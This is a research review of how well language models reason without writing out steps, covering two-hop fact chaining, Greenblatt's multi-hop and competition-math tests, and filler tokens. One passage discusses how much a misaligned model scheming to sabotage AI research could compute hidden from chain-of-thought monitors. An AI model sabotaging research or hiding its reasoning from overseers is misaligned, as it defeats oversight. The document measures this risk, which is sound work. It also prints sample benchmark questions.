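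Balesni and colleagues called the failure on separately learned facts the "Two-Hop Curse" and wrote that it might be a fundamental limitation of language models. They found a similar pattern with real facts, where nine leading models failed every no-CoT question in more than half of the categories tested, even though they knew the individual facts.

A later experiment by the team changed that interpretation. They taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact, about an invented person, and relied on what it already knew for the second. For example, they taught it that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Because she was invented, no document from the model's original training could have linked her to the answer.

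Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the new fact over 99% of the time and the natural one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without CoT, well above chance. The team concluded that language models can definitely chain two separately learned facts without CoT, but how this ability changes with model size remained unclear. They also warned that such tests can overstate a model's ability if it uses shortcuts, or understate it if the training is artificial.

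### A limit of the design or of the training

These results left two explanations for why models so often fail. One is that a network runs its layers in a fixed order and can't return to an earlier one to look up a fact. Suppose a network has stored the host of the 1984 Olympics in its lower layers. If the question mentions 1984, those layers can look up the host. If the network has to work out the year first, 1984 may become available only above the layers that hold the fact, and the network would need a second copy higher up. According to Yang and colleagues' summary in the SOCRATES paper, *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that the bridge entity may appear too late or not at all. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, from the research group EleutherAI, also supports this explanation. Its experiments suggest that transformers have to learn each fact twice to answer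 two-hop questions without CoT, but only once if they can write out the steps.

The other explanation is that models don't learn to combine facts unless their training text includes examples of combined facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models recalled up to 97% of single facts but answered almost no two-hop questions. When the training text also included two-hop statements about some of the people, accuracy on new two-hop questions rose as high as 76% for those people but stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else. Karmim and colleagues called this "a pretraining failure, not a capacity limit". However, their largest model had under a billion parameters, and the added statements didn't teach the models a general skill of combining facts.

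A finding in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) may reconcile these results. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts, some of which also appeared in two-hop examples during training. The model could combine two facts if the second had appeared in such examples, even if the first never had, but it failed if the second had appeared only on its own.

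The experiments with invented facts fit this rule. Models have presumably had practice, from ordinary text, at using the creator of Scala as the second of two facts, so they can connect it to a new first fact about an invented person. Hay's birthplace had appeared only on its own, as had the facts about the people that Karmim and colleagues' models failed on. The rule might also explain the difference between countries and years in SOCRATES, if writers more often mention a country indirectly and then state a fact about it than they do with a year, but nobody has shown this.

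Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's upper layers never learning to look up facts. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers mostly pass it on. Two changes largely fixed this. One was extra training that taught the upper layers to use single facts, without any two-hop examples. The other was recurrent depth, which reuses the same layers so that whatever they learn is available for both hops. Both explanations are partly right, because a standard transformer doesn't automatically learn to use a fact in the second hop, but training can teach it to. The evidence comes mainly from a very small model, and larger ones may work differently.

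The general ability to chain facts seems to develop slowly in ordinary training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question even when the prompt contained all the facts. Llama 3 8B, about the same size, answered some questions of this sort in Balesni and colleagues' test, so size alone can't explain the failure. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues found that the number of layers a small model needs grows in proportion to the number of hops, while the training data it needs grows exponentially. Two hops are at the easy end of that range, and Gemini 3 Pro has since answered 60% of the two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*.

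## Two, three and four chained facts: the January 2026 test

Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two-hop questions comes from a test Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published in January 2026, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. Studies from 2022 to 2024 had mostly stopped at two hops. Greenblatt wanted questions about real facts that could extend to three or four hops, and that models could not answer correctly by guessing or by remembering that two names go together.

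### Numbers as links

Greenblatt linked the facts with whole numbers. For example, selenium's atomic number is 34, which can lead to the 34th state to join the United States, the 34th Academy Awards or, by adding 1900, the year 1934. Numbers can connect unrelated facts this way, so few documents are likely to mention both the first and last items of a chain.

Most chains start with a question whose answer is a number, such as an element's atomic number, a famous person's age at death or the number of seats a state has in the House of Representatives. That number then leads to another element, a state, or the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America title. The chain can go on to a state's motto, flower or number of counties, or to the year or day of the month a winner was born. It can continue from the number of counties or the day of the month, since these are also numbers.

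| Hops | Example question, slightly reworded | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus rubidium's atomic number? | 37 → Roger Martin du Gard |
| 3 | What is the motto of the state whose place in the order of joining the union equals selenium's atomic number? | 34 → Kansas → "Ad astra per aspera" |
| 4 | Take the literature laureate for 1900 plus magnesium's atomic number. Which element's atomic number equals that person's day of birth? | 12 → Gerhart Hauptmann → 15 → phosphorus |

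Adding 1900 doesn't count as a hop, because it requires no fact.

To limit guessing, Greenblatt chose question types whose answers and intermediate numbers vary enough that always guessing the most common value would be right less than 5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is presumably decent at guessing, scored very low on two-hop questions, which suggests that this worked. Greenblatt also avoided steps that a model can do automatically. For example, writers so often put "17th US president" next to Andrew Johnson's name that a model can practically treat the two as the same, which would turn a two-hop question about his birthday into a one-hop question.

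Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason first. Its errors without chain of thought are therefore almost all failures to chain facts it knows. The same may not be true of older models. The scores, unlike the compositionality gap, include questions whose individual facts the model doesn't know, so some of GPT-4's wrong answers could come from not knowing who won a particular Oscar.

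### Scores from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro

| Model | Released | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9.7% | 3.9% | at or near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 31% | 7% | at or near chance |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 60% | 34% | at or near chance |

The Claude and Gemini scores are with filler tokens after the question, without which Gemini got 46% and 18%.

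The odds of a correct answer on two-hop questions rose about fourteenfold in 32 months. Three-hop ability is more recent. GPT-4's 3.9% on three-hop questions is no better than guessing could produce, and Opus 4's 7% is only slightly better, so Gemini is the only one of the three models that clearly chained three facts.

Newer models did not always do better. Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5, which came out six months later. One reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that Opus 4.5 may be a smaller model, since Anthropic charges a third as much for it, but this is a guess because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes. However, Opus 4.5 did slightly better than Opus 4 at adding two recalled numbers.

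Gemini's lead also depends on which facts the questions use. Greenblatt made a second two-hop set from facts that seemed better known, keeping only questions that end in a state or an element and dropping the award winners. Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on this set, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%, so Gemini's lead shrank from 29 points to one. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is much better at recalling who won which award. Changing the questions also changed the worked examples in the prompt, and Gemini generally behaved erratically, so Gemini's fall may mean little. Still, part of the apparent progress between these two models could be better recall of prize winners, with little change in the ability to chain facts.

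The dataset also has only a handful of question types, nearly all about elements, American states, awards and ages. Results varied even within one question type. Gemini got the motto question right with selenium but wrong with rhodium and cadmium, which lead to Utah and Arizona. It also missed a question that goes from nickel to the state flower of Texas, although neither fact is obscure. Greenblatt looked through 20 of Gemini's right and wrong answers and saw no strong pattern.

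Gemini may also have reasoned before answering, since Google does not let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt tried to prevent this with 20 example questions and a prefilled opening to the reply. Greenblatt sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many developers' models, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. Gemini's scores could be too low because the model rarely receives such prompts and loses credit whenever it reasons. They would be too high if Gemini sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter failed to return the text. Greenblatt put the chance of a large overestimate from this at a bit under 10%.

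Gemini is unlikely to have been reasoning secretly. Greenblatt capped replies at 20 tokens, which leaves little room for hidden reasoning, and raising the cap made no substantial difference to the scores. Gemini also failed on four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 got more than 95% of these right when it could reason, so Gemini should have done well on them if it had been reasoning secretly.

### The drop at four hops

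Gemini scored 60% on two-hop questions and 34% on three-hop questions, so its three-hop score was 57% of its two-hop score. The drop from one hop to two was proportionally similar if Gemini knows nearly all the single facts, as Opus 4.5 does, because its one-hop score would then be nearly 100%. If a fourth hop had reduced the score by the same proportion, Gemini would have scored about 19%. It actually scored around the guessing rate, which is below 5%.

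We can infer much less from the other models' four-hop failures. The same calculation for Opus 4 predicts a score below 2%, which this test could not distinguish from guessing.

We would expect a sudden drop if the network were running out of layers. If recalling each fact takes up a stretch of layers, the model can make only as many hops as it has stretches, however well it knows the facts. The results of Yao and colleagues on small models fit this explanation, but they also point to a shortage of suitable training data, since ordinary text rarely combines four unrelated facts in one statement. They do not predict that a model of Gemini's size should stop at three.

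The individual steps in the four-hop questions may also be harder than those in the three-hop questions. All the four-hop examples that Greenblatt printed pass through either a prize winner's day of birth or a state's number of counties. Models can recall these facts when asked directly, but people rarely use them as a step towards something else. Many of the three-hop questions avoid them or need them only at the end. If the four-hop steps are harder, the 19% estimate is too high, because it assumes that the extra hop is no harder than the others.

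### When the facts are in the prompt

Greenblatt ran another experiment that helps separate following a chain from recalling the facts in it. The prompt included a table for each hop, such as a list of years with each year's winner of the physics Nobel. The model only had to find an entry in one table, read the value beside it, and look for that value in the next table. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

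Opus 4.5 had scored lower than Opus 4's 31% on two-hop questions when it had to recall the facts. Repeating the text adds no layers to the network, so Opus 4.5 seems to have enough layers for four dependent steps when each step only requires matching text. This makes a shortage of layers less convincing as the whole explanation, and suggests that much of the difficulty lies in recalling a stored fact partway through a chain.

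The argument has gaps. Recalling a fact may use more layers than matching text does, so a network with enough layers for four matches might have enough for only two or three recalls. The model could also have joined neighbouring tables before it reached the last copy of the question, which would shorten the chain. Greenblatt tested only Opus 4.5 on the tables, because it was cheaper than Opus 4 and easier to test than Gemini, so there is no Gemini table result to compare directly with its four-hop failure.

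A reader asked what danger these results bear on, since a model that wanted to sabotage AI research would hardly need to connect facts it had never seen together. Greenblatt replied that multi-hop questions may reveal a more general weakness of single forward passes, though it isn't clear what such questions correspond to in real scheming. Greenblatt also expects that a misaligned model would have to recall some of the facts it needed, but that those facts would be much more closely associated than atomic numbers and Oscar winners. If so, the scores on recalled facts probably understate what such a model could work out without writing its reasoning down, and the scores with tables overstate it.

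### Adding facts instead of chaining them

Some questions require several facts that don't depend on one another. For example, Greenblatt asked models to add Rosalind Franklin's age at death to the number of crusades to the Holy Land. The network can look up both numbers at the same time and then add them.

Models were better at adding facts together than at chaining them. Gemini got 89% of the two-fact sums right, compared with 60% of the two-hop questions. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times. The advantage on longer sums was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. Greenblatt had roughly expected models to get half of the five-number sums right, but they got fewer.

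Wrong answers to the longer sums were often close. With six facts to add, Gemini came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, although the typical total was 288. Its answers tended to be too low, especially with three or four numbers, perhaps because it sometimes left one out. A score that counts only exact answers gives no credit for these near misses. Chained questions don't allow near misses, because a model that is off by one when it works out which state it needs will pick the wrong state and give the wrong motto.

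In another version, the model had to add two facts and then name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Gemini's score fell from 89% to 36%, and Opus 4.5's from 85.7% to 7.3%. The periodic table is about as well known as any list of facts, so lack of knowledge can't account for a fall of this size. Although the two question sets differ slightly, because the harder one leaves out atomic numbers as starting facts, this is some of the clearest evidence in the study that models have trouble when a look-up depends on the result of an earlier step.

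### Leo Gao's prediction

Greenblatt took the sums from a prediction the AI researcher Leo Gao made in January 2023. Gao suggested that future language models would still struggle to combine facts without CoT, and turned this into a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, titled *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*. By the end of 2025, a model had to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. In a harder version, it had to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

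The rules required a recognisable transformer with no special training on such questions and no examples of them in its prompt. In the comments, Gao explained that the model had to answer such questions reliably, not just get one right by luck. A model that is about 99% accurate at recalling simple facts, and about as accurate at simple arithmetic, should get about 98% of the combined questions right. Gao would accept 96%, but 70% would mean something was wrong.

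People betting on the question had already seen why one answer proves little. One reported that an earlier Gemini model had correctly answered the uranium question and a similar one about gold and Einstein. Someone replied with an equally easy pair of facts for which the model's answer was far off. Another found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept giving a total one too high.

By the end of 2025, models could answer the easier question reliably. Greenblatt reports that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts, and that Opus 4.5 needed no examples. On the harder question, Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without them, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts.

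Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both bets should pay out for "yes". That seems right for the easier question as worded. The harder one is less clear, because Gemini normally needed example questions in its prompt to stop it from reasoning, and Gao's rules did not allow examples. However, Greenblatt did find a longer prompt that worked without examples for the harder question.

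The models fell short of the stricter standard in Gao's comments. On other questions that add an atomic number to an age at death, Gemini scored 91.5% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.1%. Opus 4.5 scored 84.7% on the wider set of two-fact sums with no examples, if the prompt repeated the question. These scores are well above the 70% that Gao called a sign of trouble, but below 96%. Gao wrongly predicted that the uranium question would remain out of reach, but models do still combine facts less reliably than they recall them, as Gao expected. In September 2026, when Subramani wrote *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, one of Gao's bets was still unsettled, and its price implied a 68% chance of "yes".

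### Later models in 2026

Subramani tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 new questions. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question. Subramani's rough summary is that Astra can manage four or five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, while Sol can manage two or three.

One group of questions is built from a single chain, with the early steps removed one at a time. In the longest version, the model has to identify the city where Albert Einstein was born, the longest river through that city, and the national capital farthest downstream on that river. It then has to count the letters in the surname of the inventor the capital's airport is named after, and name the element with that atomic number.

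| The question starts from | Steps left | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The step counts include counting the letters, which doesn't require recalling a fact. Astra still did much better on the four-step and five-step versions than any model had done on Greenblatt's four-hop questions. The 20% on the longest version is weaker evidence because it represents only 4 correct answers in 20 attempts. Most inventors' surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that skipped the chain and guessed an element with an atomic number in that range would be right about one time in seven.

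The effect of an extra step varied widely. Astra's score fell by two-thirds when the question started from Einstein instead of his birthplace, Ulm, although that fact is well known. Another pair of questions was about a physicist whose first name begins like the name of a grain. The shorter version named a drink, while in the longer one Astra had to identify a country from its flag and then recall its national drink. Astra got both right every time. A single rate of loss per hop, like the one used for the 19% estimate, is therefore only a rough guide.

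These results can't extend the series from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro because Subramani wrote different questions, did not hold guessing below a fixed rate, and warned that the hop counts in the post's charts might be off by one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* provides supporting evidence. It tested Astra on a much larger collection of tasks and found clearly higher performance on those that need sequential steps, including a multi-hop look-up task.

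Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer, meaning one with recurrent depth, and suspects that this explains much of its advantage, because looping gives the model another chance to look up facts stored in its early layers. That would help with fact lookup, which was much harder for Opus 4.5 than following a chain through tables. But Astra and Sol also differ in other ways, so Subramani's comparison can't isolate the effect of looping.

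## Competition mathematics answered at once, December 2025

On 26 December 2025, six days before the chained-fact test, Greenblatt reported in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes on competition mathematics, and that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. Unlike questions about Oscar winners, competition problems contain nearly all the information needed to solve them, so a model seldom fails because it doesn't know a fact, but it has to find a method as well as carry it out.

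### The problem set

A companion post published four days earlier, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), describes the problems. Greenblatt aimed to collect varied problems that would take the median AIME participant between one and ten minutes. The AIME is a US contest for high-school students who did well in the AMC, an earlier round.

The obvious sources of problems, past AIME and AMC papers and the widely used MATH collection, turned out to be unusable. Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of these problems without writing out its reasoning, and it did about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, which strongly suggests that the problems were in its training data.

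Greenblatt therefore assembled 907 problems from less familiar sources. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, a contest for American middle-school students, and about 250 from Hungarian high-school competitions. About 40 more come from the latest HMMT, a high-school tournament held after Opus 4.5's training data ended. Many of the problems need only basic algebra and some arithmetic. Greenblatt shares the set only on request, to keep it out of future training data.

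Opus 4.5 extracted the problems from PDF files with little checking. Greenblatt expects that more than 2% have a wrong answer or some other defect. Most of the problems must be sound, because Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of them when it could reason for up to 12,000 tokens.

In the no-CoT condition, Greenblatt gave the model ten example problems with bare answers and told it to reply with only a number. Greenblatt also prefilled the replies of Claude models with "Answer:" and, for models that don't allow prefilling, put the word at the end of the question. Many models did slightly better when the problem appeared five times in the prompt, and the 3.5-minute horizon is for those prompts. With them, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems in the three-to-four-minute range. Greenblatt estimates that repeating the problem lengthens a capable model's horizon by a factor of about 1.3, so Opus 4.5's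 horizon would be a little over two and a half minutes if the problem appeared only once.

### A problem of about 3.5 minutes

One problem in the three-to-four-minute range describes an isosceles trapezoid with legs of 30 cm, diagonals of 40 cm and a longer base of 50 cm, and asks for its area. A solver might write these steps:

1. A leg, a diagonal and the longer base form a triangle with sides of 30, 40 and 50. Since 30² + 40² = 50², the leg and the diagonal meet at a right angle.
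2. The area of this triangle is 30 × 40 ÷ 2 = 600.
3. Measured from the 50 cm side, its height is 2 × 600 ÷ 50 = 24, which is also the height of the trapezoid.
4. Each leg spans √(30² − 24²) = 18 cm of the longer base.
5. The shorter base is 50 − 2 × 18 = 14.
6. The average of the two bases is (50 + 14) ÷ 2 = 32.
7. The area is 32 × 24 = 768 square centimetres.

Each step needs the result of the one before, so the chain is seven steps long, compared with four for the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk. Opus 4.5 answered the seven-step problem correctly without writing down any of the steps.

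The model may have solved the problem in fewer steps by recalling a familiar triangle. In a right triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, the height onto the longest side is 2.4, and it divides that side into 1.8 and 3.2. A solver who remembers these lengths can skip most of the steps by multiplying them by ten to get 24, 18 and 32, and the area is then 24 × 32. Nobody has examined which method the model used, so its success doesn't show that it can carry out seven dependent steps in one forward pass.

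Opus 4.5 failed another problem with a similar time estimate. In a triangle, sin A = 3/5 and cos B = 5/13, and the task is to write cos C as a fraction in lowest terms and multiply the numerator by the denominator. The missing values are cos A = 4/5 and sin B = 12/13, so cos C = (3/5 × 12/13) − (4/5 × 5/13) = 36/65 − 20/65 = 16/65, and the answer is 16 × 65 = 1040. A network could find both missing values at once and then both products at once, which leaves about four steps in sequence. The model failed even though this is fewer steps than in the written solution for the trapezoid, so human solving time is only a loose guide to how hard a problem is for a single forward pass. Greenblatt printed ten randomly chosen problems in this range, and Opus 4.5 solved six of them.

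### Human times that a model estimated

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate the median time a typical AIME qualifier would need for each problem and, in the same prompt, to rate its difficulty from 1 to 10. The model could reason for up to 4,000 tokens per problem. No students were timed on these problems. Greenblatt then fitted the logistic curve that METR uses for software tasks.

Estimated times are common in this kind of work. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its updated software suite that take eight hours or more. But all the times in Greenblatt's set are estimates, and the same model made the estimates and achieved the headline result.

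How much this matters depends on the pattern of the errors. Suppose first that students need twice as long as Opus 4.5 estimated on every problem. Every model's horizon then doubles, so 1.75 minutes becomes 3.5, and 3.5 becomes 7. If the models with those two horizons were released nine months apart, the horizon still doubled in nine months. Multiplying all the times by a constant multiplies every horizon by the same constant, which cancels when one horizon is divided by another.

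Now suppose that the error grows with difficulty, so that the true time is the estimated time raised to some power k. The estimate is then right for one-minute problems and increasingly wrong for longer ones. Taking logarithms gives

log(true horizon) = k × log(estimated horizon)

so every doubling on the estimated scale is k doublings on the true one, and the doubling time is nine months divided by k.

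| Pattern of error | Earlier model's true horizon | Opus 4.5's true horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 min | 3.5 min | 9 months |
| Students need twice as long on every problem | 3.5 min | 7 min | 9 months |
| Long problems take longer than estimated (k = 1.5) | 2.3 min | 6.5 min | 6 months |
| Long problems take less time than estimated (k = 0.75) | 1.5 min | 2.6 min | 12 months |

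The earlier model is invented, and its release comes nine months before Opus 4.5's.

The second row also covers the choice of reference group. AIME qualifiers are strong young mathematicians. If an ordinary adult takes three times as long as they do, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about ten minutes of that adult's time. The 3.5 minutes is a weaker result than the nine months because, even with perfect estimates, it depends on whose time is counted.

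An error that grows with difficulty could make progress look faster or slower than it was, and it is hard to say which. Greenblatt doubts that Opus 4.5's estimates mean much below half a minute. If the model estimates half a minute for trivial problems that take students ten seconds, the true times are more spread out than the estimates, and the real doubling time is shorter than nine months. Random errors have the opposite effect, because the longest estimates are more likely than others to be too high and the shortest to be too low. Unless the model already allows for this by avoiding extreme estimates, the true times are less spread out than the estimates, as in the last row, and progress has been slower than it looks.

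A good fit can't rule out either kind of error, because the logistic curve fits equally well, with a different horizon and slope, if the true times are a constant multiple or a power of the estimated ones. Timing AIME participants on a sample of the problems would be a much better test, and it should be fairly quick, since most of them take a few minutes.

The difficulty ratings could also be circular, since Opus 4.5 might rate a problem as quick because the problem is easy for it. The contaminated contests are some evidence against this. The model's success on them was unrelated to its ratings, so the ratings can't simply reflect which problems it can answer.

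### Checking for remembered answers

Greenblatt applied the same test for memorization to the new set. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 solved fewer problems as the estimated difficulty and time rose, and the decline was smooth within each source. Success at a given difficulty didn't differ much between sources, including the HMMT problems, which were too recent to be in the training data. There were only about 40 HMMT problems, so the comparison could miss a moderate effect.

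Greenblatt thinks most of the problems are probably in the models' training data, but usually without the answer beside them. The smooth decline makes widespread memorisation unlikely for the two Opus models. It is weaker evidence about models from other developers, and about whether newer models have memorised more than older ones. If they have, that would make the trend too steep.

Greenblatt also tested models on program-generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where the double slash means division rounded down. This test doesn't require data on how long people take to solve the problems. With each expression stated once, GPT-4 got 10.5% right, Opus 4 got 44.0% and Opus 4.5 got 46.8%. The models can't have memorised the answers to such expressions, so at least some of the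 improvement since GPT-4 is in computation.

Some models rank differently on the two sets. Qwen3 235B, an open-weight Chinese model, solved 31.6% of the competition problems when each was stated once, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4's 30.2%. But on the generated arithmetic, it scored 16.2% and Sonnet 4 scored 28.3%. Qwen3 may be better at the parts of a competition problem that aren't arithmetic, or it may have seen more of the problems before.

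### The models behind the trend

Greenblatt tested 21 models on the competition problems. The table gives ten models' scores with each problem stated five times. The last column roughly converts those scores to horizons, anchored to Opus 4.5's horizon of 3.5 minutes. Stating the problem five times raised Opus 4.5's score from 45.2% to 51.2%, and Greenblatt estimates that this repetition usually lengthens the horizon by about 0.4 doublings. A full doubling therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer on this set by about 1.8.

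| Model | Released | Score | Approximate horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 16.5% | 0.5 min |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 21.9% | 0.8 min |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 26.1% | 1.0 min |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 29.8% | 1.2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 27.3% | 1.1 min |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 (preview) | 46.9% | 2.9 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 42.3% | 2.3 min |
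| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53.7% | 3.9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 51.2% | 3.5 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 31.0% | 1.3 min |

From Opus 3 to Opus 4.5, the approximate horizon doubles 2.2 times in just under 21 months, or once every nine and a half months, which agrees well with Greenblatt's figure of nine months. However, the figure is based on little more than two doublings.

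The doubling time depends on which models are compared. It is nearly a year if the comparison starts from GPT-4 instead of Opus 3, and about two years for OpenAI's models alone, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The two-year figure depends on including GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.1, released a month earlier, scored 20.3%, less than four points above GPT-4. A doubling time of nine months describes Anthropic's most capable models over this period reasonably well, but it fits the industry as a whole poorly.

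Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and it is harder to be sure that Gemini wasn't reasoning before it answered.

The weakest models' horizons are too uncertain to establish the early part of the trend. Greenblatt left GPT-3.5, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5 out of a chart of horizons in the companion post because the set has too few problems that take under half a minute. If a model fails most of the easiest problems, its horizon is below the range of the data, and fitting a curve can't estimate it reliably. GPT-4 is close to that limit, so the twelve-month figure that starts from it deserves less weight than the one that starts from Opus 3.

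The shape of the curve matters for stronger models too. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons on software tasks by up to 35%. A cut that large would reduce Opus 4.5's horizon to 2.3 minutes. The effect is probably smaller here, because Opus 4.5 solved about half of the set and there are many problems near its horizon. Opus 3 solved about a fifth, so its horizon depends more on the assumed curve, and an error there would change the doubling time. Chance in the selection of problems adds less uncertainty. With 907 problems, it moves Opus 4.5's score by about three points either way, which corresponds to a horizon between 3 and 4.1 minutes.

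## Extra meaningless tokens and repeated questions

Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two-hop questions and Claude Opus 4.5's 3.5-minute horizon both depend on extra text in the prompt. Gemini's prompt included filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) between the question and the answer, while Opus 4.5's used problem repeats, stating the same problem five times. Neither technique adds information, and most models before 2024 gained nothing from either, so including them in the measurements affects how fast no-CoT ability seems to have grown.

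### More positions, the same number of layers

A network runs all its layers at every position in the text, even if the token there is only a dot. It can therefore do some work on a question at the filler tokens that follow it, then use the results at the answer position. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, compares the network to a circuit. Extra tokens make the circuit larger, but the number of layers still limits the length of its longest path.

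A result computed in one layer can be used at later positions only in higher layers, no matter how many positions there are. Writing a step down avoids this limit because the result goes back in at the first layer. Filler tokens can't carry a result back this way because the tester chooses them in advance.

Sachan gives finding a greatest common divisor as an example of a task that could benefit. For 84 and 36, the usual method divides 84 by 36, leaving 12, then divides 36 by 12, leaving no remainder, so the answer is 12. The second division needs the remainder from the first. With enough spare positions, a network could instead test every number from 1 to 36 at the same time and pick the largest that divides both.

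Filler placed before the question shouldn't help, because the network processes it without access to the question. Repeating the problem adds token positions, as filler does, and also lets the network process the opening words again with the whole problem available.

### The early results

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with strings of dots, up to the length of its longest chain of thought. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight multiple-choice tests, and it fell slightly on some. However, real reasoning raised the score by 15 points on algebra word problems but by less than 5 points on six other tests, and it lowered the score on the eighth, so most of the tests left little room for the dots to help.

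Sachan found no gain for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 either. GPT-4 scored about 10 points higher on the word problems of GSM8K but showed no clear gain on three other math tasks. Nobody has explained this well. One reader pointed out that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on GSM8K.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can use filler despite these failures. It tested a four-layer network of 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The network is given a list of items such as 01, 10, 73 and 27 and has to output whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every digit position. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 are both 10.

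A list of 12 items contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs. The network can add one pair at each filler dot and check in the next layer whether a third item completes the sum. On these lists, it scored 100% with dots and 66% without them, which is close to guessing.

The network learned this only after special training, in which half of the examples showed the pair sums written out in a form it could also compute in parallel. Networks trained on filler alone reached only about 71% on a slightly longer version of the task. Training on reasoning in which later steps depend on earlier ones did not teach networks to use filler. Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but expected later models to benefit if ordinary text contained enough parallel problems and enough examples of how to solve them.

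### Which models gain

By December 2025, many models did better with filler tokens or repeated problems, without special training. Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51% (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Giving the model five copies of the problem worked equally well.

| Model | Released | Problem stated once | Stated five times | Counting to 300 |
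|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 19.2% | 21.9% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 19.2% | 19.1% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 20.9% | 26.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 (preview) | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 24.5% | 25.6% | 24.8% |
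| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |

Opus 3 is the earliest model with a measurable gain, but later release dates don't reliably predict one. GPT-5.1 and Haiku 4.5 came out more than a year later and showed no clear gain. The score without extra text isn't a reliable predictor either, since GPT-4o and Opus 3 both started at 19.2%. Greenblatt thinks models start to benefit from repeats at a fairly sharp threshold of capability, which is related to their score without extra text but not determined by it. Above the threshold, the horizon grows by roughly 0.4 doublings for every model. The benefit from filler seems to appear more gradually and level off at about the same size.

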